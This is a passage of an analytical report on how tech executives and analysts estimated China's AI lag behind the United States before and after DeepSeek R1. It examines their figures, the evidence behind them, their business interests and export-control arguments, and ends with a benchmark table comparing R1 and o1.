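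Wang soon put less weight on chips. In *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the transcript of a 1 May event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, he said that the Chinese laboratories behind DeepSeek and Qwen had "many fewer computational resources than we did" but were "certainly on par" with the American frontier, which he credited to algorithms and data. This doesn't strictly contradict what he said at Davos, because 50,000 H100s would still have been half of what Musk's xAI had in a single cluster. But he was now largely agreeing with the Chinese executives about their algorithms, after using the chips in January to explain why they were only partly right.

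He also told CNBC that the controls would limit Chinese labs "on a go forward basis". He therefore thought China had caught up for the moment but would struggle to keep pace. This view was much less alarming than the headlines that followed.

### The "AI war" and what Scale sold

Two days before the interview, and the day after Donald Trump's inauguration and the release of R1, Scale AI took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* saying that America must win the AI war. Wang sent Trump a letter the same day, with recommendations that included more energy and infrastructure for AI. Scale AI had presumably planned this campaign before anyone there had seen R1, which then gave Wang a vivid example for it. The slogan was certainly older, since the record of the House Armed Services Committee's July 2023 hearing, *Man and Machine*, includes an essay by Wang called "The AI War and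 How to Win It".

The campaign matched Scale AI's defence business. In May 2023 the company launched Donovan, a decision-making tool that Wang described as the first large language model on a classified US government network. By 2025 it was building Thunderforge, a system of AI agents for military planning, with the Pentagon's innovation unit and its Indo-Pacific Command. Wang told CSIS that an early trip to China, where every AI company he visited was working on facial recognition and surveillance, convinced him that his company should do defence work. Some employees left over the decision. Wang grew up in Los Alamos, where his parents were physicists at the nuclear weapons laboratory, and his conviction seems real, though it was also profitable.

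In March 2025 Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. They argued that if one country openly tried to build AI far beyond everyone else's, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and opposed an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it would provoke such attacks. This position is harder to reconcile with Wang's advertisement, since a country can't simply win a war of that kind. The three still wanted America to compete by making more of its own chips, and they wanted governments to track advanced chips closely. Wang's story of 50,000 smuggled H100s, if true, would have been a strong argument for tracking them.

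Over the following months, he assessed computing, data and algorithms separately. In testimony to a House committee in April, Wang (2025) said that export controls had helped to keep America ahead on computing "for the time being", but that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers were closing in. He gave his most complete estimate in June at the AI+ Expo in Washington, where he put America ahead on computing and China ahead on data, and called the two countries "neck and neck" on algorithms (The National, 2025). He proposed a national data reserve to help America catch up. Data, the one area where he said America was behind, was also Scale AI's business. He may have been right, since he knew that business better than almost anyone, but he offered no measurement that an outsider could repeat, although he had done so for R1.

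Later that month Wang left Scale AI, which sold data to DeepSeek's American rivals, to lead AI development at one of them, Meta. McKenna had reported that in January Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was setting up war rooms of engineers to study DeepSeek.

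## Jensen Huang: "nanoseconds behind"

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, seems not to have publicly estimated how far China trailed in AI before January 2025. His remark in September 2025 that the Chinese were "nanoseconds behind us" is one of the best-known estimates of the lag, but without an earlier estimate to compare it with, there is no revision to explain. He had, however, argued against export controls before R1.

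In May 2023 Huang told the Financial Times that if Chinese companies couldn't buy American chips, "they'll just build it themselves", a remark the Washington Examiner repeated in *US-China chip war risks ‘enormous damage’ to tech industry, Nvidia CEO says* (2023). According to the South China Morning Post, he said Chinese companies were already starting to build rivals to Nvidia's processors. He also said Nvidia had no contingency plan for losing the country, because "there is only one China". The controls were then affecting about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue. Huang therefore held his view of the controls, and had a financial reason to, at least 20 months before R1, though he only began to add that China was close in 2025.

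### First reactions to R1

Nvidia responded on 27 January 2025, the day its shares fell. According to The Edge Malaysia's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips* (2025), the company said DeepSeek's work showed how useful Nvidia's chips were to the Chinese market, and that serving DeepSeek's users would take more of them. Nolan's *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff* (2025) reports that Huang thought investors had misread R1, a view he gave the next month in an interview with the data-storage company DDN. Wccftech quotes him blaming a "mental model" in which an AI, once trained, answers every question instantly.

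A reasoning model does far more computing for each answer. If enough people use such models, demand for chips can rise even while training gets cheaper. This is a reasonable argument about global chip demand, but it isn't evidence about China's lag, since it would apply equally well if DeepSeek were an American company.

Huang made a clearer claim about China on 30 April, during a trip to Washington. He told reporters that "China is not behind", then said, "China is right behind us. We're very, very close." These statements contradict each other. King and Hordern (2025) report in *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports* that he singled out Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that also designs AI chips. He left it unclear whether he meant Huawei's chips, models like DeepSeek's or Chinese technology in general.

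### What was nanoseconds behind?

Huang used the phrase on the BG2 podcast of 26 September 2025, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). The investor Brad Gerstner had asked where Nvidia stood in China and what America should do to win the AI race. Huang rejected three claims he had heard about China: that it could never build AI chips, that it couldn't manufacture, and that it was years behind. "Is it two years? Three years? Come on", he said. "They're nanoseconds behind us."

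In Huang's remark, "they" most naturally means Chinese chipmakers, because it comes straight after a mention of AI chips and manufacturing. But Huang didn't say so, and journalists interpreted him differently. midian182's TechSpot article *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls China "nanoseconds behind" the US in chips* took him to mean chips and pointed out that people usually put China's chip industry several years, or even a decade, behind. Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us* took him to mean AI, and PC Gamer took him to mean both.

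If he meant chips, the remark is hard to reconcile with his sales pitch earlier in the same interview, that customers would still choose Nvidia if its rivals gave their chips away. He asked listeners to imagine a rival chip as good as Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation, and said that Nvidia's current generation, Blackwell, was 30 times better. A data centre with a fixed supply of electricity would therefore give up most of its revenue by using the free chip. In June, Fortune (2025) had reported that Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, put Chinese chips one generation behind Nvidia's. By Huang's numbers, a one-generation gap can make even a free chip not worth using. The factor of 30 was a boast, but even a threefold gap would be serious.

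Huang went further on 5 November, telling the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". Later that day he sent the news site Axios a softer statement that began, "As I have long said, China is nanoseconds behind America in AI." Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) prints both. The Axios statement added the words "in AI" to his remark on the podcast, released less than six weeks earlier.

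Nolan (2025), in Fortune's AI newsletter, described the second statement as walking back the first. But the two don't strictly conflict, because the first is a forecast and the second describes the present. A country can be behind and still be on course to win, as Schmidt had said of China in 2023.

No measurement could confirm or refute either statement. "Nanoseconds" was obviously a figure of speech, but Huang gave no literal figure and named no chip or model. It was unclear whether he meant chips or AI as a whole, so neither a chip comparison nor evidence that Chinese models were seven months behind could settle whether he was right. His forecast had no date, and he didn't say what would count as winning.

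### Five layers, and a number at last

On 3 December 2025, CSIS head John Hamre asked Huang whether America was really losing. Huang joked that it had been "a very good headline" that left out the explanation. He then divided AI into five layers and judged each separately, according to CSIS's transcript, *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025).

| Layer | Who was ahead, according to Huang | What he based it on |
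|---|---|---|
| Energy | China | It has twice as much as America, and its supply is growing |
| Chips | America, by "generations" | He thought everybody recognized this |
| Infrastructure | China, in speed of building | An American data centre takes about three years |
| Models | America by about six months at the frontier, but China "way ahead" on open source | No evidence given |
| Applications | Unclear, though America risked falling behind | His guess that 80% of Chinese people expect AI to do more good than harm, and few Americans do |

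This is Huang's most useful estimate because outsiders can check parts of it. His six-month figure for models is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025. He also put the American lead in chips at several generations. He had made the "nanoseconds" remark on a podcast ten weeks earlier, and the new estimate either reverses it, if he meant chips, or widens the gap to six months, if he meant models.

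Huang used the same number in January 2026 at CES, the consumer electronics show. Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), a transcript of the keynote, records him saying that R1 "caught the world by surprise" and set off a worldwide movement in open models, which he said were still "solidly" six months behind the frontier. That figure compares open models with the best available, not China with America, although many of the strongest open models were Chinese. Huang admired R1, but his estimate was a typical one.

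### The case that bans speed China up

Huang's arguments were better than his slogans suggest. *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025) identifies three in his November remarks: China's energy, its researchers, and the risk that American bans will spur Beijing to close the gap.

The argument about bans starts with Nvidia's former share of the Chinese market, which Huang put at 95% on the podcast. Few Chinese developers had any reason to struggle with local chips until the controls stopped them from buying the best in the world. The developers' money then goes to Huawei and other local suppliers, which can spend it on better designs, and their engineers write the software that the local chips lack. At CSIS, Huang compared this with 5G mobile networks. He said Huawei had a billion phone users at home to itself and used them to grow large enough to export to much of the world.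 He expects China to export its AI technology in the same way.

In Taipei on 21 May 2025, Huang concluded, "I think, all in all, the export control was a failure." *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports that he put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 50% by then and said the controls had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster.

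A fall from 95% to 50% shows that Nvidia lost customers, but local chips could have gained them without getting any better, simply because the law kept the better ones out. Huang's figures on growth bear more directly on the argument. He told CSIS that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year, while the industry elsewhere grew by 20% to 30%, and that at those rates it "doesn't take long to catch up". If China's industry began at a tenth of the size of its rivals', and they grew by 25% a year, the time to draw level would be:

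ln(10) ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.25) ≈ 4.9 years

That is soon enough to worry Washington. But the calculation assumes that the doubling continues for five years, and it counts how much each side produces, even if all of a country's chips are two generations old. It also can't show how fast the Chinese industry would have grown without the controls, and Beijing was subsidizing chipmakers long before October 2022.

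Energy may be the strongest part of his case, because it explains how a country with worse chips could keep up in models. An inefficient chip needs more electricity for the same work, which matters less where electricity is cheap. In the Financial Times interview, Huang said Chinese subsidies made it affordable for companies to run local alternatives to Nvidia's chips. "Power is free", he said, as quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says China 'Will Win' AI Race With US* (2025). But cheap power only helps if Chinese factories can make enough chips to use it.

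Huang's argument about researchers depends on whether he was counting those in China or Chinese researchers anywhere. In Taipei he said that China "has" half of the world's AI researchers, but at CSIS he said that half of them "are Chinese", and many Chinese researchers work in American laboratories. On the podcast, Gerstner passed on a guess from one such researcher that 90% of the top AI graduates of Chinese universities had wanted to come to America three years earlier, and that only 10% to 15% still did. Huang called this a serious concern. If the guess is even roughly right, most of China's advantage in talent was still to come when R1 was released.

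Controls could also slow Chinese models for several years and still leave China with a stronger chip industry. Huang stressed the boost to the chip industry, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, stressed the slowdown in models and wanted tighter controls. Three years after the first controls, Huang judged that America was generations ahead on chips, which suggests that even if the controls had sped up China's chip industry, it was still far behind.

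### What Nvidia stood to gain

Huang had more money directly at stake in export policy than anyone else who gave an estimate. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that he expected China's AI chip market to reach about $50 billion within a few years. Nvidia had just taken a $5.5 billion charge because the US government had begun requiring a licence to sell the H20. The government later let Nvidia sell the chip in return for 15% of the proceeds, but by September China appeared to be rejecting it. Huang said he had told investors to expect nothing from China, and in the same interview called it one of the most important markets in the world.

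His remarks often came shortly before or after decisions that affected those sales. He said China was "right behind us" in the same month as the H20 restriction, on a visit to Washington where he was asking for looser export rules. Combs (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*, notes that the November remarks came after he failed to persuade the Trump administration to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China. The timing doesn't prove he was insincere, because reporters ask about China when it is in the news, and he had been making the same argument since 2023.

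Gerstner told Huang that sceptics thought he just wanted to sell more chips. Huang replied that wanting the American economy to grow "doesn't make me wrong". That is fair, as far as it goes. A chip seller also takes some risk in saying publicly that a competitor has nearly caught up, though perhaps not much when few of its customers outside China were likely to switch to Huawei. But Huang offered no evidence that China was only "nanoseconds behind".

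By July 2026, Huang sounded much less alarmed. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a cheap model close to the frontier, chip shares had fallen again, and some American developers and officials wanted to restrict Chinese models. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), Huang said there was "zero possibility" of China running American companies off the road, and that the market had misunderstood Kimi as it had misunderstood DeepSeek. In November 2025, he had said China was going to win. Fear of China supported his case then for lighter regulation at home and for competing in the Chinese market, but by July it threatened open models that he expected to increase demand for his chips.

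A more charitable explanation is that Huang has never cared much about the lag in models. On the podcast he said AI was "not a new species" but a new kind of computing, and he told Axios that it wasn't a race with an endpoint. On that view, a six-month lead in models matters much less than whose chips the world's developers build on. He was still defending sales to China in April 2026, in a long interview with Dwarkesh Patel. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complained that in the first half Huang gave no hint that Nvidia was anything but an ordinary hardware business. People who expect AI to transform military power or speed up its own development have reason to care about six months. Huang mostly argued as though they were mistaken about what AI is, so no measurement of the lag would settle their disagreement with him.

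### The smuggled computers

In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of anyone diverting Nvidia's AI chips to China (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) treats this as a change of position, and NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had never acknowledged the smuggling before.

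In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. He wrote that America must win the global AI competition and should always get the most advanced chips first, but the statement contains no estimate of China's lag. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to justify his sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

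The admission weakens his argument about the controls. He had said in Taipei that Chinese researchers who couldn't get enough Nvidia chips would "use their own". Some evidently broke the law to get Nvidia chips instead, which they would have had little reason to do if they could buy enough equally good chips at home. Some Chinese progress since 2022 may also have come from smuggled chips, and tighter enforcement could have slowed it. How much of the progress came from smuggling is unknown, and the admission doesn't settle whether DeepSeek had the 50,000 H100s that Wang described.

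## Dario Amodei and others who kept the lag at months

On 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had "produced a model close to the performance of US models 7-10 months older". He thought many of the claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership were greatly overstated. Jensen Huang gave a similar estimate in December 2025, saying Chinese models were about six months behind.

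If Amodei was right, people who already followed the field had little reason to change their estimates because of R1. Several others who gave figures over the next year also put the lag at months. Most seem to have published no earlier figure, so it is harder to show that they thought the same before R1.

### How Amodei got seven to ten months

Amodei compared V3, not R1, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's leading model. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to 12 months before the essay, and that DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December, or about two months before it. Subtracting gives the range:

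9 − 2 = 7 months

12 − 2 = 10 months

Outsiders can check when Anthropic released Sonnet, but not when it trained the model. By Amodei's account, Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, in June 2024. DeepSeek released V3 in December, about six months later. Amodei's estimate instead measures the lag between when each company had its model. Anthropic had apparently held Sonnet back for a couple of months or more after training it, while DeepSeek released V3 within weeks. Subtracting one to four months from his estimate makes it comparable with a lag based on release dates, such as Epoch AI's.

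Amodei's figure was also a minimum, because he said V3 had only come close to Sonnet, which was already seven to ten months old. He wrote that Sonnet was still "notably ahead" on many tests, some of them Anthropic's own. He thought V3 was much worse at real-world programming and better only at some very narrow tasks.

But Amodei's comparison may combine the age of the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the abilities of the second, an improved model that Anthropic released under the same name in October 2024. He didn't say which version he meant. The day after his essay appeared, *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, objected that the October version was the one that beat V3 at programming.

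The objection weakens the claim that Sonnet was still ahead more than it weakens the range itself. If V3 roughly equalled the June version and trailed the October one, then DeepSeek had matched a model that Anthropic trained seven to ten months earlier, and the range was a fair estimate instead of a minimum. The lag would have been much shorter only if V3 had also equalled the October version, which was two months old. Amodei's estimate is probably still sound, but it relies on a comparison with a single American model, chosen by the company that made it.

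### Why he measured V3

Amodei would have estimated a shorter lag if he had based his estimate on R1. He accepted that R1 essentially replicated o1, with similar results, and R1 came out less than seven weeks after o1. But he considered R1 much less interesting than V3, which he called "the real innovation" and said should have made people take notice a month earlier.

Amodei credited DeepSeek with two engineering advances in V3. One was a better way of managing the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that a model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text each time it adds a token. The other extended a method called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. He thought producing R1 from V3 was probably very cheap, and he expected the leaders to pull ahead again as they spent more on training for reasoning.

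Anthropic had a reason to play down reasoning models because, as Hugging Face pointed out, it didn't yet offer one. Still, DeepSeek's later account of R1's cost supports Amodei on this point, and SemiAnalysis, which sold no models, made much the same argument. His essay is less fair to DeepSeek's research, since it doesn't mention the experimental model R1-Zero, arguably the hardest part of the work to dismiss as copying.

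He also said the public had noticed R1 and not V3 because R1 showed users its reasoning as it worked, while o1 showed only the final answer. That was a product choice unrelated to how capable the model was.

Amodei kept his estimate of the lag but revised his count of the companies at or near the frontier. In an interview published a week after the essay, he told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology, that Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably China's most capable developer for over a year. He said the news for people only now noticing DeepSeek was that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies able to make frontier or near-frontier models. He called this a milestone and said it concerned him. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm what it thought of DeepSeek in early 2024, but his essay reads as if he had studied V3 before the panic.

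### Why a good Chinese model made him want tighter controls

Amodei had argued for stronger export controls a few weeks before R1 came out. Afterwards he wrote that DeepSeek's work made them "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", although the controls were supposed to stop Chinese companies from building such models.

The cost of reaching any given level of capability falls every year, but companies spend what they save on better models, so the best ones keep getting more expensive. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips. American companies would have those chips, but China's own would not be good enough by then, so China would have to buy or smuggle American ones. Export controls can't stop a company from collecting 50,000 chips, which he valued at about $1 billion, but trade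 worth $100 billion is very hard to hide. If the controls held, only America and its allies would have this kind of AI, at least for a while, and they might be able to use it to build still better AI and make their lead last.

In this argument, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are evidence that China's engineers are as good as America's. Before those releases, worse engineering could have explained why China was behind. If the engineers were equally good, chips were the main advantage America had left, and giving that advantage away would hurt America more than people had thought. More efficient training adds to the harm, since each chip sold to China would then produce more.

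This is a reasonable argument about the future, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that the controls had already worked. Amodei guessed that the big American developers had at most two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and he described DeepSeek as "not substantially more resource-constrained" than they were. In that case, a shortage of chips can't explain much of the seven to ten months. He did see some success in the mixture of chips that DeepSeek reportedly owned, because without controls it would have bought only the best chips. Like Alexandr Wang, he had said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but he corrected this in a footnote to 50,000 Hopper chips of several kinds.

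Much of Amodei's case depends on his argument that V3 was, at best, on the expected trend of falling costs. If DeepSeek had matched the frontier for far less than that trend would predict, millions of chips might not have been necessary.

Others drew the opposite lesson from the same model. On the day of Amodei's essay, the Washington think tank Brookings published *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary arguing that the controls might be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's ingenuity. In a rebuttal that appears in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese AI engineer argued that controls might change the pace of the competition but couldn't keep China out of it. Amodei could accept most of that, since he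 was asking for a lead at a particular moment and told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years.

In March, Gregory Allen, who runs the AI centre at CSIS and also supports the controls, gave a reply that was more awkward for Amodei. Amodei had asked whether China would get millions of chips. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Allen answered that it would within a year or two, if Huawei's chips count. Officials had told him that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had made more than two million pieces of silicon that ended up with Huawei. Each of Huawei's best processors needs two, so that was enough for about a million processors, before losses in assembly. Allen estimated that each processor had roughly 60% of an H100's performance when running models. They were much worse for training, and their software was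 poor, so Amodei's argument still had some force, but it had to rest on the quality of the chips as well as their number.

### What Anthropic stood to gain

Amodei ran a company that competed with DeepSeek for customers, and he wanted Washington to restrict DeepSeek's access to chips. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank that thought DeepSeek had strengthened the case for controls, pointed out that lifting them would raise chip prices for American companies as Chinese buyers entered the market. Anthropic needs enormous numbers of chips, so it would benefit from controls even if they did nothing for national security. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* unkindly summed up his position as a preference for living under all-powerful AI owned by Americans rather than by the Chinese.

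But these interests favour different estimates. Amodei had reason to make the lag sound long to reassure customers and investors, but short to frighten Washington into tightening the controls. An estimate of seven to ten months serves neither purpose particularly well, which is a small point in its favour. People with no models to sell also shared his view of policy. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the research organization RAND, called for smarter controls rather than their removal.

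Amodei also wanted a long lead for safety reasons. He told ChinaTalk that if America were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its AI safe and still be in front, but if the two countries were level, neither would dare to slow down. He estimated that America was seven to ten months ahead, so a six-month pause would have cut its lead to between one and four months. America didn't have a two-year lead in January 2025, and he was asking for policies that might create one.

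### Google's year-plus and six months

Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Google's parent company Alphabet, gave one of the month's longest estimates at Davos in the week of R1's release. "We're probably a year-plus ahead in models", she said, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025), though she added that the outcome wasn't a foregone conclusion. She spoke before the share-price fall, at a meeting where technology executives were calling for more data centres and the right balance of regulation.

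It is unclear which models she had in mind, since R1 beat Google's own reasoning model on Humanity's Last Exam, whose results came out during the same meeting. She may have been counting models that Google had not released, or repeating an estimate from before R1. Bloomberg quoted no evidence for the figure, and without a second statement from her, we can't tell whether R1 changed her mind.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave no figure for the lag at first. In February 2025 he told Bloomberg Television in Paris that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve" and had shown no new "silver bullet" technologies, as Fortune (2025) reported. His view was close to Amodei's, and he too runs a rival of DeepSeek.

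A year later, in January 2026, Hassabis told a CNBC podcast that Chinese models were perhaps "only a matter of months behind", and closer than people had expected one or two years before (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*). In a Bloomberg interview that month, summarized by Stellar Moments, he put the lag at "maybe only six months behind, not one or two years". He also called the West's response to DeepSeek a massive overreaction and named ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the most capable Chinese company.

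So Hassabis thought the lag had turned out shorter than people expected, but he didn't attribute the change to R1. According to TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he cited models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, and he doubted that Chinese developers had yet produced breakthroughs of their own. The same article also reports him as saying that the gap would close in a matter of months. But a country can stay months behind indefinitely, and Gülen's quotation is only about how far behind China was, not when it would catch up.

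Porat and Hassabis may have been comparing different models, and only Hassabis worked on building them, so their two estimates aren't enough to show that Alphabet cut its estimate in half within a year.

### Two Chinese executives

Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, looks like a better example of someone whose estimate should have fallen sharply. In a podcast published on 3 April 2024, he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that China was "probably two years behind the top models" (Digital Commerce 360, 2024). He partly blamed American limits on chip exports. Le reports in *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’* that Tsai said the restrictions had "definitely affected" Alibaba, and that he expected China to learn to make advanced chips itself in the long run.

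Tsai's two-year estimate was probably too long, even though he knew the industry from the inside and the estimate was unflattering to his own company, Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. If China had been two years behind in April 2024, its best model would have been no better than the best American one of April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. Epoch AI's measured lag was then near its peak of only 14 months. Tsai may have been thinking of how long Alibaba would need to catch up without better chips, which could well be longer than the lag.

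After R1, Tsai talked about the gap between Alibaba and DeepSeek. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2025, according to TechNode (2025), he said that Alibaba's staff had read DeepSeek's papers and asked, "Holy cow, how come we have fallen behind?" The company's head of engineering cancelled the Chinese New Year holiday and told people to sleep in the office. Alibaba was frightened by how far it had fallen behind another Chinese company, two months after Eric Schmidt had named Qwen as a rival to the best American models. TelecomLive's *There cannot be a winner in US-China AI race* reports that in September Tsai called the contest "a long marathon" that nobody could win, and said that what mattered was how quickly people adopted AI. He gave no new figure on either occasion, so there is no later estimate to compare with his two years.

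Kai-Fu Lee once ran Google's business in China and later founded the AI start-up 01.AI. In an interview that Reuters published on 25 March 2025 and The Standard reprinted, he said that China had previously had "a six to nine month gap" and been behind in everything, but was now "probably three months behind in some of the core technologies" and ahead in a few areas. Free Malaysia Today's reprint, *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025), omitted from its headline that the three-month figure applied only to some core technologies.

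Lee did revise his estimate, and he attributed the change to DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and its skill in the software that runs large groups of chips. But his earlier estimate was already in months, and he gave it only in hindsight. When he spoke to Bloomberg in May 2024, he offered no estimate of the lag and said that until then no Chinese chatbot had been good enough to give the country its own ChatGPT moment, according to Fortune (2024). He was launching his own chatbot at the time, so "until then" was partly a sales pitch. By March 2025 he was selling software that helped companies use other developers' models, and good, free Chinese models were likely to help that business.

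Lee's estimate later rose again. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* that in November 2026 Lee put Chinese open-weight models six to 12 months behind the biggest American developers' models. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one covers a few core technologies and the later one covers whole models. Still, the later range is longer than the lag he remembered from before R1. Like Schmidt, he gave his lowest figure soon after an impressive Chinese release.

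Others besides Lee remembered the lag shrinking before R1. An analyst named Ding told Fortune (2025) in March 2025 that the gap had begun to close in autumn 2024, especially in open-source models, which agrees with what Schmidt said at the time. But recollections given after January 2025 are weak evidence of what people believed before then, particularly since Tsai and Schmidt, two of the best-informed people to give figures in spring 2024, had both put the lag at two years or more.

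### CSIS and Recorded Future

Allen's CSIS report, published on 7 March 2025, contains two estimates that are easy to mix up. One is that America could not realistically hope to lead the race to human-level AI by "more than a year or two", however strict its export controls were. Lim (2025) loosened this limit to "more than a few years" in the opening paragraph of the news story *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*, but quoted the original correctly further down.

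Allen said that DeepSeek's models were broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first version of Sonnet did come out in mid-2024, which would make the lag about six or seven months, but OpenAI did not preview o1 until September or release it until December. Allen said that the gap had narrowed significantly but gave no earlier figure. He thought that the improvement in performance and cost followed existing trends, and that the only surprise was that a Chinese laboratory had achieved it. Amodei had said almost exactly the same, and Allen quoted him, so their opinions are not fully independent.

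Recorded Future, an American company that sells intelligence on security threats, tried to measure the lag over time. In Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), published in May 2025, its analysts put Chinese models three to six months behind. They relied mainly on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess:

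expected share of votes for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of their contests. For each month, the analysts took the best American and Chinese ratings and found how much earlier an American model had reached a score similar to the best Chinese one.

By this measure the lag had moved between three and six months since January 2024, and R1 briefly pushed it below three. But 01.AI's Yi-Large had also done this in May 2024, when its rating was similar to the one Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had reached in February. So in the same month that Lee complained about Chinese chatbots, his own company had a model that voters put within three months of the frontier. If these figures are right, R1 was the second model in eight months to bring the lag below three months, and nobody needed to revise an estimate from years to months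 because of it.

There are, however, good reasons to doubt that the lag was so short in early 2024. Epoch AI used benchmarks and measured a much longer lag at the time. People who vote on answers to everyday questions reward clear, pleasant writing and may not notice that one model is much better at difficult mathematics. Small differences in rating also mean very little, so the lag depends on how close two scores must be to count as "similar". The figure for R1 is also questionable because Recorded Future gave two different dates for o1, the model it matched with R1. The first, September 2024, would make the lag four months, not under three, and the second, 17 December, would make it about one month.

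The company, which sells warnings about threats, compared the alarm over R1 to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American leaders had poor information about how many missiles the Soviet Union had and feared that the United States was behind. Satellite photographs later gave them better data.

### Before and after

Lee is the only person here who gave a figure for both periods, and he gave both after R1.

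| Who | Estimate before R1 | Estimate after R1 | Evidence named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | No figure | Seven to ten months (January 2025) | Training dates of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and V3, and test results |
| Ruth Porat, Alphabet | No figure | "A year-plus" (January 2025, in the week of R1's release) | None |
| Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | Six to nine months, recalled in March 2025 | About three months in some core technologies (March 2025); six to 12 months for open-weight models (November 2026) | DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and software engineering |
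| Joe Tsai, Alibaba | About two years (April 2024) | No figure | Limits on chip exports, for the earlier estimate |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No figure | About six months (January 2026) | Models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu |
| Gregory Allen, CSIS | No figure | Level with US models of mid-2024; no future lead of more than a year or two (March 2025) | DeepSeek's papers, and Western researchers who reproduced some of the results |
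| Recorded Future | Three to six months during 2024, calculated in 2025 | Under three months in January 2025; three to six months in May 2025 | Chatbot Arena ratings, benchmarks and expert opinion |

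## How close R1 came to the American frontier

DeepSeek said that R1 was on par with o1, which was true in competition mathematics. On a wider range of tests, R1 scored slightly below o1 but above every American model publicly available before December 2024. The lag is harder to determine because the same scores give either six weeks or more than seven months, depending on the start and end dates used.

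### Ten tests against o1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues give scores for both models on ten tests. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 65.9 | 63.4 |
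| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

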